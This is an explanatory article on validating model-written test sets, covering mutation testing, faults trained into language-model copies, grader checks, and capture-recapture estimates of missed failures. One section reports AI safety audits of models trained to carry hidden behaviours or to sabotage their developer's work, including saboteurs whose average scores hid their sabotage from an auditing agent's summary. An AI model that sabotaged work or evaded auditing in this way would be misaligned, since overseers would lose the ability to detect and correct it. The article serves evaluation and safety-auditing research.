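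This is a small study by a single author, and an AI assistant drafted the manuscript. Two of the four modules in the main comparison come from Otterson's own projects, although one passage gives the number as three. Otterson published the protocol in advance and released the records of each run, which makes the figures easier to check than most. The figures support the claim that survivors are useful feedback more strongly than the claim that another company's model makes a better Critic.

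### Faults in code that models write

The classic validity studies used faults that people had made. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual measures of a test suite still work when models write both the program and the tests. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve the tasks in four collections of Python problems. They compared the results with reference solutions and found 73,785 faulty programs, more than half of which were easy to catch. They kept only the faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered, and of those only the hardest for each task and model, which left 6,066.

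They then built small suites from model-written tests, adding a test only if it raised the chosen measure. The measures were statement coverage (the share of statements the tests run), branch coverage (the share of condition outcomes they reach) and the mutation score. A suite triggered a fault if one of its inputs made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, and detected the fault if a test also failed as a result. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and collection.

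| Measure that guided the choice of tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% |

Hamidi and colleagues write that mutation testing marginally outperforms the other two. It triggered more faults than branch coverage on one of the four collections, but these averages don't support the general claim. The differences are small either way, and the same number of randomly chosen tests did nearly as well.

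More importantly, the gap between the two columns shows that the suites reached a third or more of these hard faults and then accepted the wrong output, because the expected outputs were wrong. The models had written the tests for the faulty programs, and earlier work by Konstantinou and colleagues suggests that a model given faulty code tends to record the code's behaviour as correct.

A high mutation score doesn't protect against this. Suppose M's date program gives every February 28 days, and M's test expects 17 March for a delivery on 15 February 2028. The right answer is 16 March, because 2028 is a leap year, but the test passes. A mutant that changes 28 to 27 returns 18 March, so the test kills it and the score goes up. The score measures whether tests react to changes in a program, not whether the program was right before the change. Otterson's procedure has the same limit, since it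 discards any test that fails on the original module, including one that fails because the module is wrong.

Better expected outputs helped somewhat. Hamidi and colleagues gave a model the triggering inputs and the task description, but not the faulty code, and had it write the expected outputs again. Detection by the suites chosen for their mutation score rose from 1.8% to 8.5% on average, while detection by the other suites didn't change. They attribute this to having changed only the expected outputs, not the inputs. But a corrected output should help any suite that contains the triggering input, so this part of the result needs checking.

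The experiment doesn't establish the paper's other suggestion, that models make different kinds of mistakes from people and that ordinary mutants therefore aren't coupled to models' mistakes. It used the hardest faults available, whereas Just and colleagues used every fault they could reproduce and isolate. These suites might miss hard human faults just as often, and finding out would require selecting human and model faults in the same way.

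## Planting faults in a language model to check a test set

A tool can't delete a leap-year statement from a language model, because what the model has learned about dates is spread across billions of numerical weights and nobody knows which ones to change. A developer can instead make a mutant by training a fault into a copy of the model. If the copy does clearly worse than the original on the test set, the test set has killed the mutant. If it doesn't, the test set would probably also miss a natural fault of the same kind and size.

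### Making the faulty copy

Suppose the rival model N has written 500 date questions to test M, and the shop wants to know which faults the questions can detect. A calendar program supplies the reference answers.

1. The staff choose a narrow fault that M doesn't have and define which inputs it affects. They decide that the copy should treat April as having 31 days. It will then give a parcel delivered on 10 April a deadline of 9 May instead of 10 May, and it will get every other delivery in April wrong too. People rather than a model should choose the faults, ideally from customers' complaints.
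2. They train the copy on examples of the fault mixed with ordinary examples, so that it otherwise behaves as before. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used 3,000 conversations that showed an unwanted behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained only a small set of added weights, which costs far less than retraining a whole model.
3. They train a second copy, the control, in the same way but with correct answers throughout.
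4. They give the faulty copy new questions that appear neither in its training data nor in the test set. If it gets most April deliveries wrong and the rest right, the fault has taken hold.
5. They run the test set on the original and both copies, and compare the failures.

The control is needed because training can change more than the developer intended. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and used two harmless versions for comparison. Even the harmless versions scored significantly worse on misbehaviour than the publicly released Claude model, so anyone who had compared the five only with the released model would have suspected them all.

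The check in step 4 removes equivalent mutants, which no test can detect because they behave like the original model. Anthropic found one when it tested Bloom on ten versions of Claude whose system prompts gave them odd habits. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the normal model. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, but a manual review found that the normal model promoted itself about as often.

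### Deciding whether the test set killed the copy

One changed verdict is enough to show that a test set detects a fault planted in an ordinary program. But two identical copies of a language model can fail on different questions, so the developer needs a statistical test to tell whether the fault caused the difference.

Suppose the original fails 10 of the 500 questions and the faulty copy fails 30. The usual test for two proportions is

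z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ is the original's failure rate (2%), p₂ is the copy's (6%), p is their average (4%) and n is 500. The result is 0.04/0.0124, or about 3.2. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large in this direction about once in 1,600 tries, so the test set has detected the fault planted in the copy.

The formula treats the two results as coming from separate samples, although both models answered the same questions. A paired test accounts for this. If the copy fails 22 questions that the original answered correctly, and correctly answers 2 that the original failed, 22 of the 24 changes are for the worse. That would happen by chance about once in 56,000 tries.

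The developer should also read the new failures. If 25 of the 500 questions concern April deliveries and the copy gets 20 of those wrong, the test set has detected the planted fault. If the new failures are all about June, the test set has detected a side effect of the training and might contain no April questions.

A single copy is also only one random result, since training with the same fault again produces a somewhat different model. Researchers who test smaller neural networks dealt with this first. *DeepMutation* (2018) planted faults in the training data, the training program or the finished network. DeepCrime, a later tool, has 24 rules for planting faults, based on real ones such as wrong labels or a badly chosen learning rate. By default it trains the original and each mutant 20 times, according to *DeepMetis* (2021), a paper on using such mutants to improve test sets. DeepCrime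 counts a kill only if the difference between the original and the mutant is statistically reliable and large enough to matter.

Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, applied the idea to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They made 4,096 mutants of seven small models, for example by weakening the rule that stops a model from seeing later words. They trained each mutant and its clean counterpart five times, matching the random starting points, and compared the results in pairs. If a fault has no effect, each pair is as likely to favour one side as the other, so the chance that all five get worse is

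(1/2)^5 = 3.1%

The next most extreme result has a probability of 6.3%, above their 5% limit, so a kill requires all five pairs to agree. They also compared clean models with each other to see how often the test gives a false alarm.

The ordinary test sets for these models detected 81.7% of mutants of models that classify text but only 55.1% of mutants of models that write it. Jahan and colleagues discarded the undetected mutants because they wanted labelled examples of faults for a diagnostic tool. Someone checking a test set would keep them and find out whether each fault had no effect or the tests were too weak to reveal it.

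The rule doesn't require the differences to be large, so five tiny losses count as a kill. About 3% of mutants whose fault does nothing would also count as killed. The benchmark took about 27,000 GPU hours, for models with at most 125 million weights. A developer working with a large language model has enough computing time to plant dozens of faults, but not thousands.

### Comparing an author that has the fault with one that doesn't

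Planting faults is also a way to measure shared blind spots directly. The design below is a proposal rather than a published experiment, and its figures are invented.

The developer plants 40 different faults, each in its own copy of M. For each fault, the unaltered M and the faulty copy each write a test set of the same size from the same prompt. The developer runs both sets on the faulty copy and on a control, and an independent oracle judges the outputs. M's sets detect the fault in 30 of the 40 copies, and the copies' own sets detect it in 18.

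| | Copy's own set kills it | Copy's own set doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M's set kills it | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| M's set doesn't | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

The two authors got different results on 16 faults, and M did better on 14 of them. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. Having the fault therefore lowers an author's detection rate from 75% to 45%. The ten faults that M's test sets missed are ordinary omissions, since M doesn't have them.

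If M wrote the test set for itself, the mutation score would be 75%, because the planted faults are ones that M lacks. The 45% is a better guide for M's own natural blind spots.

The copies might also write worse tests because the extra training damaged them. To check this, the developer can have each copy write a test set for a copy with a different fault. If those sets detect about 75% of the faults, damage doesn't explain the gap.

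A planted fault may not be a blind spot. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often reported the planted behaviour when asked, until further training taught them not to, which suggests that the models were aware of it. A copy trained on thousands of April questions might also write about April more often than M does. Either effect would help the copy find its own fault, so the figure for a natural blind spot could be below 45%.

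The developer can reduce the problem by training only on examples of the fault. In *AuditBench*, models trained on documents describing their behaviour disclosed it more readily than models trained on examples of it. The developer can also count how many questions M and the copy each wrote about the affected inputs. If the copy wrote more, the training has probably biased it towards the topic.

### Planting faults in answers to test a grader

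Checking a grader takes less work, because the developer can plant the faults in the answers and doesn't need to train anything. Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, did this for diagrams that show the main concepts of a software system and how they relate. They took 50 diagrams with written descriptions and made 547 faulty versions, each with one defect. Three language models, each with two prompts, then listed the problems in every diagram. A program counted a planted defect as caught, or "killed", if one of the listed problems was close enough to it in meaning.

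The graders killed 82.4% of the mutants overall, but the rate depended heavily on the defect.

| Planted defect | Share detected |
|---|---|
| An attribute is missing | 62.3% |
| A class (a concept) is missing | 72.6% |
| A relationship is missing | 72.8% |
| A class from an unrelated field has been added | 95.8% |
| An attribute from an unrelated field has been added | 97.8% |

Graders were worse at noticing what was missing than what was out of place. Planted faults that are easy to catch can therefore inflate the overall score, as they can when testing programs.

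A grader can also score well by reporting many problems. GPT-5-mini detected 86.6% of the planted defects, almost as many as GPT-5.3-Codex (87.1%). But when people checked the problems reported in unaltered diagrams, they judged only 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's reports justified, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3-Codex's. Across the six combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the detection rate and the share of justified reports was 0.624, and the two measures ranked 11 of the 15 pairs in the same order. The human judgements are not very reliable, since the annotators initially agreed on only 65% of the reports.

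The shop could test a grader by moving 100 correct deadlines a day later and mixing them with 100 unaltered ones. A good grader rejects the first group and accepts the second. M would grade most of them correctly, but for the delivery on 15 February 2028 it would accept the altered deadline of 17 March and reject the correct one. The altered deadlines would therefore expose M's leap-year fault if they included such a case.

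### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

AI safety researchers plant faults for a related purpose. They train a model to have some unwanted behaviour, then ask an auditor to find it without being told what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an early exercise in which teams of people looked for a hidden objective in a model that exploited flaws in its training rewards. Later studies used language models as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel.

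| Exercise | What the researchers planted | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human auditing exercise, 2025 | One hidden objective | Four teams of people | Three teams found it |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | Ten behaviours | A language model | It found seven |
| *AuditBench* | 14 behaviours, each in four models | Claude Haiku 4.5, chat only | It was right in 35.5% of runs |
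| *AuditBench* | The same | Claude Haiku 4.5 with the best tool | It was right in 58.0% of runs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Sabotage in three of five models | Anthropic's auditing agent alone | It exposed one saboteur |
| Treutlein and colleagues | The same | The agent and a researcher | They classified all five correctly |

The rates aren't comparable. In *AuditBench*, for example, the auditor could make ten guesses per run, and one correct guess was enough. Bloom's nine out of ten should be treated separately because a researcher tells Bloom which behaviour to test for, whereas an auditor has to think of the fault first. Bloom's result shows that a model can write a test for a fault somebody has named.

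Variety in the inputs made the biggest difference in *AuditBench*. The best tool had another model write many different text openings for the model under test to continue. A fixed collection of scenarios helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. When Claude Haiku 4.5 could read the results of Petri's standard scenarios, it detected a habit of giving in to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but an excessive concern for animals in only 37, down from 60. The model relied on Petri's findings and explored less on its own.

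The sabotage exercise also shows how an average can hide a fault that the tests have triggered. The agent produced about 2,100 conversations per audit and almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. But two of the saboteurs had average scores no worse than the harmless models', and the agent didn't mention sabotage in its summary. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A developer who compares only total failures could miss a planted fault in the same way.

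### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Mutation testing is based on the assumption that a real fault is a small departure from a nearly correct program. A language model's natural faults come from its training as a whole, and there is no correct version of the model to compare it with. These faults may also have several causes. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) notes that DeepCrime changes one thing at a time, while real faults in neural networks can combine several changes.

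Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, measured how much this matters for 86 real faults in the training data or training code of neural networks. They used two measures, which can be simplified as follows:

coupling = inputs that expose both the mutant and the real fault ÷ inputs that expose the mutant

overlap = inputs that expose both ÷ inputs that expose either

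Suppose 10 inputs expose a mutant, 40 expose the real fault and 6 expose both. Coupling is then 0.6, but overlap is only 0.14. In the study, most rules that plant a fault before training had typical coupling above 0.5 but overlap of about 0.15 to 0.25. A test that kills such a mutant therefore has a reasonable chance of exposing the real fault, but the mutant represents only part of what the real fault does. Rules that alter the weights of a finished network generally scored lower on both measures, which is a reason to plant faults by training.

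These were programming and data errors in much simpler networks, so the figures may not apply to gaps in what a language model has learned. A developer can make planted faults more like natural ones by copying verified failures from real use and planting some faults together. Even if the faults are unrealistic, those that the test set misses still point to gaps in its coverage.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of it, whereas a natural problem may be more diffuse. This mainly concerns auditors who examine a model's internal workings. A test set uses only the outputs, so whether it detects a fault depends mostly on how often the copy fails. The April copy gets 80% of April deliveries wrong. If it got only 20% wrong, the same 25 questions would produce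 5 extra failures instead of 20, z would drop to about 1, and the test set would miss the fault.

The developer should therefore plant each fault at several strengths, as Jahan and colleagues did for many of theirs, and report the weakest version that the test set kills. The training method matters too. Averaged over all the tools in *AuditBench*, auditors identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models to audit and 22.2% on the hardest, although the behaviours were the same. A kill rate from a single training method depends as much on that method as on the test set.

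Side effects can make a fault look easier to find than it is. The saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained were meant to sabotage only Anthropic's work, but they also sabotaged some unrelated programming tasks, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. For the April fault, the shop can check the copy on deliveries in March, May and June before running the test set. If the fault has spread, the staff can retrain the copy with more correct examples from those months. If it still affects some of those deliveries, they should count only the failures on April deliveries towards a kill.

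## Estimating the failures that were missed, with a worked audit

A developer can plant chosen faults to learn which of them a test set can detect. The developer may also want to know how many of the model's natural failures the test set missed. Engineers have three ways to estimate that number from the failures they have already found, but a shared blind spot can make all three estimates wrong.

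Suppose the shop now has M answer every kind of customer question about returns, from deadlines to refunds for damaged goods. A failure type is a group of wrong answers with the same apparent cause, such as ignoring leap years. Unknown to the shop, M has 100 failure types. Two models unrelated to M, called N and P, each write 1,000 difficult questions. The questions they tend to write can expose only 50 of the 100 types, and ignoring leap years is not one of them. N's questions expose 40 types and P's expose 30, with 24 in common, so the shop knows of 46.

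### Scaling up from planted faults

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed error seeding, in which someone inserts known faults into a program and testers then look for planted and natural faults together. If they find half of the planted faults, they have probably found about half of the natural ones. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) gives a formula that amounts to

natural faults in total ≈ natural faults found × planted faults ÷ planted faults found

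The staff plant 20 faults, each in its own copy of M, and the questions by N and P expose 18 of them. The estimate is 46 × 20/18, or about 51 failure types, which would leave only five to find. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's method. A rough 95% interval for the shop, allowing only for chance in how many planted faults the questions expose, runs from 47 to 67, far below the true number of 100.

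The estimate is wrong because the staff planted mistakes that came easily to mind, and those are also the mistakes that N and P test for. *Fault-Based Testing* compares this error to estimating the number of trout in a lake from the share of tagged chub that anglers catch, which works only if both fish are equally easy to catch. If the planted mistakes had been as hard to find as M's natural ones, the questions would have exposed about 9 of the 20, and the estimate would have been 102.

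*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the method's assumptions on 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. The researchers made 408 copies with one planted error each and measured the average time to failure. Both planted and natural errors could be extremely hard to find, and the researchers took this as support for treating the two as about equally difficult. That is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that a given batch of planted errors has the right mix. Errors of the same type also varied in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one. The shop avoids part of this last problem by counting natural failures on the unaltered M.

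N and P must not know what the staff planted, since tests aimed at planted faults would find too many of them. The shop should also count natural and planted faults by the same standard. If a natural failure type counts after one verified wrong answer, but a planted fault counts only after a statistically significant rise in failures, the planted faults will look harder to find and the estimate will be too high.

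### Counting the failures seen only once

Fuzzing means running a program on very large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats it like a survey of wildlife, with each input as one captured animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. This lets testers use the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking:

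chance that the next input shows a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ inputs run

Of the 40 failure types that N's 1,000 questions exposed, 12 appeared in only one question. The next question from N therefore has about a 1.2% chance (12/1,000) of exposing a new type. This is because a question picked at random from the 1,000 has a 1.2% chance of being one of the 12 that exposed a type the other 999 did not, and the chance should be about the same for the next question.

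Böhme uses a related formula, called Chao1, to estimate the total number of types. For large samples it is approximately

total types ≈ types found + (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice)

If eight of N's types appeared twice, the estimate is 40 + 144/16, or 49.

Böhme tried these formulas on AFL, a widely used fuzzer, while it tested an image-processing library for a week. The types were the different paths that inputs took through the code. The first two totals in the table follow from the published counts.

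| Time | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | About 6,370 |
| 24 hours | About 5,090 | 95 | 42 | About 5,200 |
| 7 days | 5,392 | Not given | Not given | 5,408 |

After 24 hours, the formula implied that AFL had found 98% of the paths it could reach, and Böhme suggests that a tester should probably stop there. But by the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the total estimated on the first day, so the true share at 24 hours was at most 94%. This error may not matter much, but it occurred even after 125 million inputs and without any blind spot.

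A blind spot causes a larger error because a type that N never writes about adds nothing to either formula. Böhme states that the estimates hold only for inputs the generator can produce, and compares this to a net that doesn't trap species smaller than its mesh. The 1.2% is the chance for the next question from N, which could be much higher or lower for the next customer's question.

The author's habits must also stay roughly constant. Suppose N picks ten of the failures seen only once and writes three variants of each, and M fails them all. That leaves only two types seen once among 1,030 questions, so the estimated chance of a new type drops to 0.2%, although N hasn't tried any new kinds of question. The shop should leave such variants out of the calculation. AFL also changes its behaviour as it runs, and Böhme found that the estimates still became more accurate over time. But those runs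 involved millions of inputs, so the result is little reassurance for a test set of 1,000.

With language models, people also have to decide what counts as one type of failure. Sorting failures into narrower types produces more types that appear only once, which raises the estimate. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking such estimates by varying the sampling unit and by using artificial programs whose true total is known. The shop could do a simple version of this by having two people sort the failures separately and reporting both results.

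The estimate is more informative when the total is known. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if each mutant counts as a type, the same approach estimates how many mutants the tests could ever kill. Suppose N's tests kill 30 of 50 mutants, and the formula estimates that the total would reach at most 34 if N wrote more tests. The other 16 are probably either equivalent mutants or mutants that can only be killed by kinds of tests N doesn't write, so reading them could reveal a blind spot.

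### Comparing what two authors found

Biologists estimate an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture. According to El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, researchers at Bell Labs were the first to apply it to software inspections, in which people read requirements or designs to find defects. The two catches are then the defects that two inspectors find separately:

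estimated total = first inspector's finds × second inspector's finds ÷ finds in common

For N and P, this gives 40 × 30/24 = 50 types. P found 24 of N's 40 types, or 60%. If P also found 60% of all types, its 30 finds imply a total of 50. The shop's list of 46 known types therefore looks 92% complete, but it is really 46% complete.

| | P found it | P missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| N found it | 24 | 16 | 40 |
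| N missed it | 6 | 54 (the formula gives 4) | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The formula assumes that P is as likely to find a type that N missed as one that N found. This is true of the 50 types that both models can expose, where P found 60% of the types N found (24 of 40) and 60% of those N missed (6 of 10). It is not true across all 100 types, because P found only 10% of the types N missed (6 of 60).

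The size of the error follows from the mathematics of coincident failures. If θ_N and θ_P are the chances that N and P find a given type, and E is the average over all types, then with many types

estimate ÷ true total ≈ E[θ_N] × E[θ_P] ÷ E[θ_N θ_P]

Here the estimate is 0.4 × 0.3/0.24 = 0.5. It is too low when the same types tend to be easy for both authors, and too high when types that are easy for one tend to be hard for the other.

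A partial blind spot can also cause this. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two inspectors checking a document with 30 defects. Each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. They ran 1,000 simulations for each mix of easy and hard defects.

| Hard defects among the 30 | Median error of the estimate | Simulations with no estimate |
|---|---|---|
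| None | −3% | 0 |
| 10 | −30% | 0 |
| 20 | −57% | 2 |
| 30 | −77% | 808 |

With 20 hard defects, the typical estimate was 13 instead of 30. In the last row, all the defects are equally hard, so the formula's assumption holds. But the two inspectors usually found no defects in common, so the formula divides by zero. The few simulations that produced an estimate had unusually high overlap, and the estimate was far too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend a corrected formula that always gives an estimate, but its median error with 20 hard defects was still −53%.

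They also point out that a poor estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose an organisation repeats any inspection that finds less than 57% of the defects, which is about the average for code inspections. If inspectors find 20 of a document's 30 defects and the formula estimates a total of 24, the true share found (67%) and the estimated share (83%) are both above the threshold, so the inspection isn't repeated in either case. For the shop, the error changes the decision, because the estimated share (92%) is above the threshold but the true share (46%) is below it.

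Studies of real inspections found the same tendency. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. A larger study published in 2000, *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content*, recommends a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. A developer could use that version with four or more author models, but this helps only with types that at least one of the models sometimes tests for.

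Past experience may help correct the estimates. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam adjusted their estimates with an experience factor and concluded that this improved them. The 2000 study also tried to correct estimates using the errors from other inspections, but it found theoretical limits to this approach, and its data confirmed them. For language models, a correction factor would probably go out of date quickly, since a new version of M or N can have different blind spots.

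### When all the estimates agree

The shop now has three estimates of how many failure types M has: 51 from the planted faults, 49 from the types seen once or twice and 50 from the overlap. *Fault-Based Testing* says that estimates derived in different ways are probably the best one can hope for. Here, their agreement would give the staff false confidence, because all three depend on what N and P tend to test.

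N and P would have found exactly the same failures in a version of M that had only the 50 types they can expose, however many questions they wrote. The staff could have used the planted faults to detect this problem, but only if they had based those faults on failures from another source.

### Checking the list against failures from outside

Customers then report 20 failure types, eight of which the shop already knew. The test set's recall, the share of outside failures it had found, is therefore 8/20, or 40%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 64%. If the test set also found 40% of all of M's failure types, the total is 46/0.4, or 115, with a range of roughly 72 to 240. That range is too wide for planning, but it excludes the estimate of 50 from the other methods.

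This is the capture-recapture formula again, with customers in place of P (46 × 20/8 = 115), so it also goes wrong if customers and author models tend to find the same failures. Customers report only the failures they notice. If M gives 17 March as the deadline for returning a parcel when the real deadline is 16 March, a customer who returns it on 10 March never finds out. Reports therefore favour common and obvious failures. If the author models also find those easily, the recall estimate will be too high and the estimated total too low.

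Repairs can distort recall the other way. If the shop repairs the 46 known types before release, customers will report only new ones, and recall will be close to zero however good the test set was. The reports must therefore concern the same version of M that N and P tested. The staff should also freeze the list of known types before reading any reports, and somebody who hasn't seen the list should sort the reports into types. Otherwise the sorter may be tempted to count a new complaint as a known type.

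Counting types also gives a rare failure the same weight as a common one. If the 20 types came from 200 reports, and 150 of those reports were of the eight known types, then the test set had found 40% of the types, which accounted for 75% of the reported failures. The shop should give both figures.

The comparison of LiveCodeBench with LeetCode by Ma and colleagues comes close to a published measure of recall. But its 20% error rate for medium problems covers only solutions that passed LiveCodeBench's tests. If those tests had correctly rejected 30 of 100 solutions, LeetCode would have found 14 more wrong solutions among the other 70, for a recall of 30/44, or 68%. If they had correctly rejected 60, recall would have been 60/68, or 88%.

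Ma and colleagues also found that tests built mainly from model-written material missed faults in human-written programs much more often than in model-written ones. Recall therefore depends on whose failures are in the outside sample, which should come from the people and uses the claim is about.

Finding many failures is not evidence of high recall. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that even GPT-Red, which outperformed human attackers, may miss kinds of attack that people find.

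### The shop's audit from start to finish

The staff want to announce that M is robust on difficult questions about returns. An evaluator runs an audit to decide what the staff can say.

1. The claim. Before any testing, the evaluator replaces "robust" with two claims that evidence can support. One is a list of M's known failure types. The other is an upper limit on how often M was wrong about returns in May, for the version of M then in use.

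2. The authors. N and P come from different companies, neither of which developed M. On 300 questions with reliable answers, M fails 30, N fails 24, and both fail 9. Independent failures would give 2.4, so N probably shares some of M's blind spots. The evaluator still uses N, but records the overlap.

3. The filtering. N and P write 2,600 drafts and refuse no requests. Before M answers anything, the staff remove 600 drafts that are duplicates or don't concern returns. They remove none because of how M did, so the filtering doesn't bias M's score.

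4. The answers. A calendar program supplies the dates, and two members of staff answer the other questions from the written returns policy. M appears to fail 200 of the 2,000 questions. A check of all 200 reveals 20 wrong reference answers, which leaves 180 verified failures of 46 types. The staff also check 200 of the 1,800 passes at random and find two wrong answers, both of known types. That suggests about 18 false passes in total, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 64.

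5. The planted faults. The questions expose 18 of the 20. Since the staff chose faults that were easy to think of, the evaluator reports this as evidence that the questions can detect such faults, and doesn't use it to estimate how many failures remain.

6. The outside samples. Customers' reports give a recall of 8/20. The evaluator also draws 300 returns questions at random from May's conversations and has people check M's answers. Six are wrong, which gives a failure rate of 2% with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

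M's failure rate on the questions by N and P was at least 9%. The evaluator reports this separately from the 2%. At the end, the evaluator may write:

> In May, M gave wrong answers to about 2% of customers' questions about returns (95% interval 0.7% to 4.3%). Tests by two unrelated models found 46 types of failure but only 8 of the 20 types that customers reported, so M probably has dozens more.

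The evaluator can't claim that M is robust, that the tests found 92% of its failure types, or that M is more reliable than N.

The next table lists the items that a report on a model-written test set should contain. The last column gives the claims a reader should reject if an item is missing.

| What to report | Why it matters | Claims that fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| The class of inputs, the model version and the claim, fixed in advance | Otherwise the evaluator can fit the claim to the result | Failure rate, improvement, comparison |
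| The author models and how far their failures overlap with those of each model under test | One model may get an easier test than another | Comparison |
| The number of drafts, refusals and removals, and the rule for removing them | Keeping only one model's failures penalises that model | Comparison, and any failure rate on the test set |
| The source of the answers and a check of the reported failures | A wrong reference answer can create a false failure | All claims, including that a fault exists |
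| A check of a random sample of passes | Shared errors can hide among them | Failure rate, improvement, comparison |
| The planted faults, who chose them and how many the tests exposed | The test set may be unable to detect the fault in question | That a clean result rules out such a fault |
| A random sample from real use | Authors don't write inputs in the proportions that users do | Failure rate in use |
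| Recall against outside failures, with its interval | Estimates from the authors' own finds omit what neither tests for | That few failure types remain |
| New inputs after a repair, and a sample from real use for both versions | The model may have learned the old inputs, and the repair may have done harm elsewhere | Improvement |

The last item can require a large sample. If the shop repairs M and expects the failure rate to fall from 2% to 1%, it would need about 2,300 random customer questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 300 questions from May are enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, but not to detect an improvement of that size reliably.
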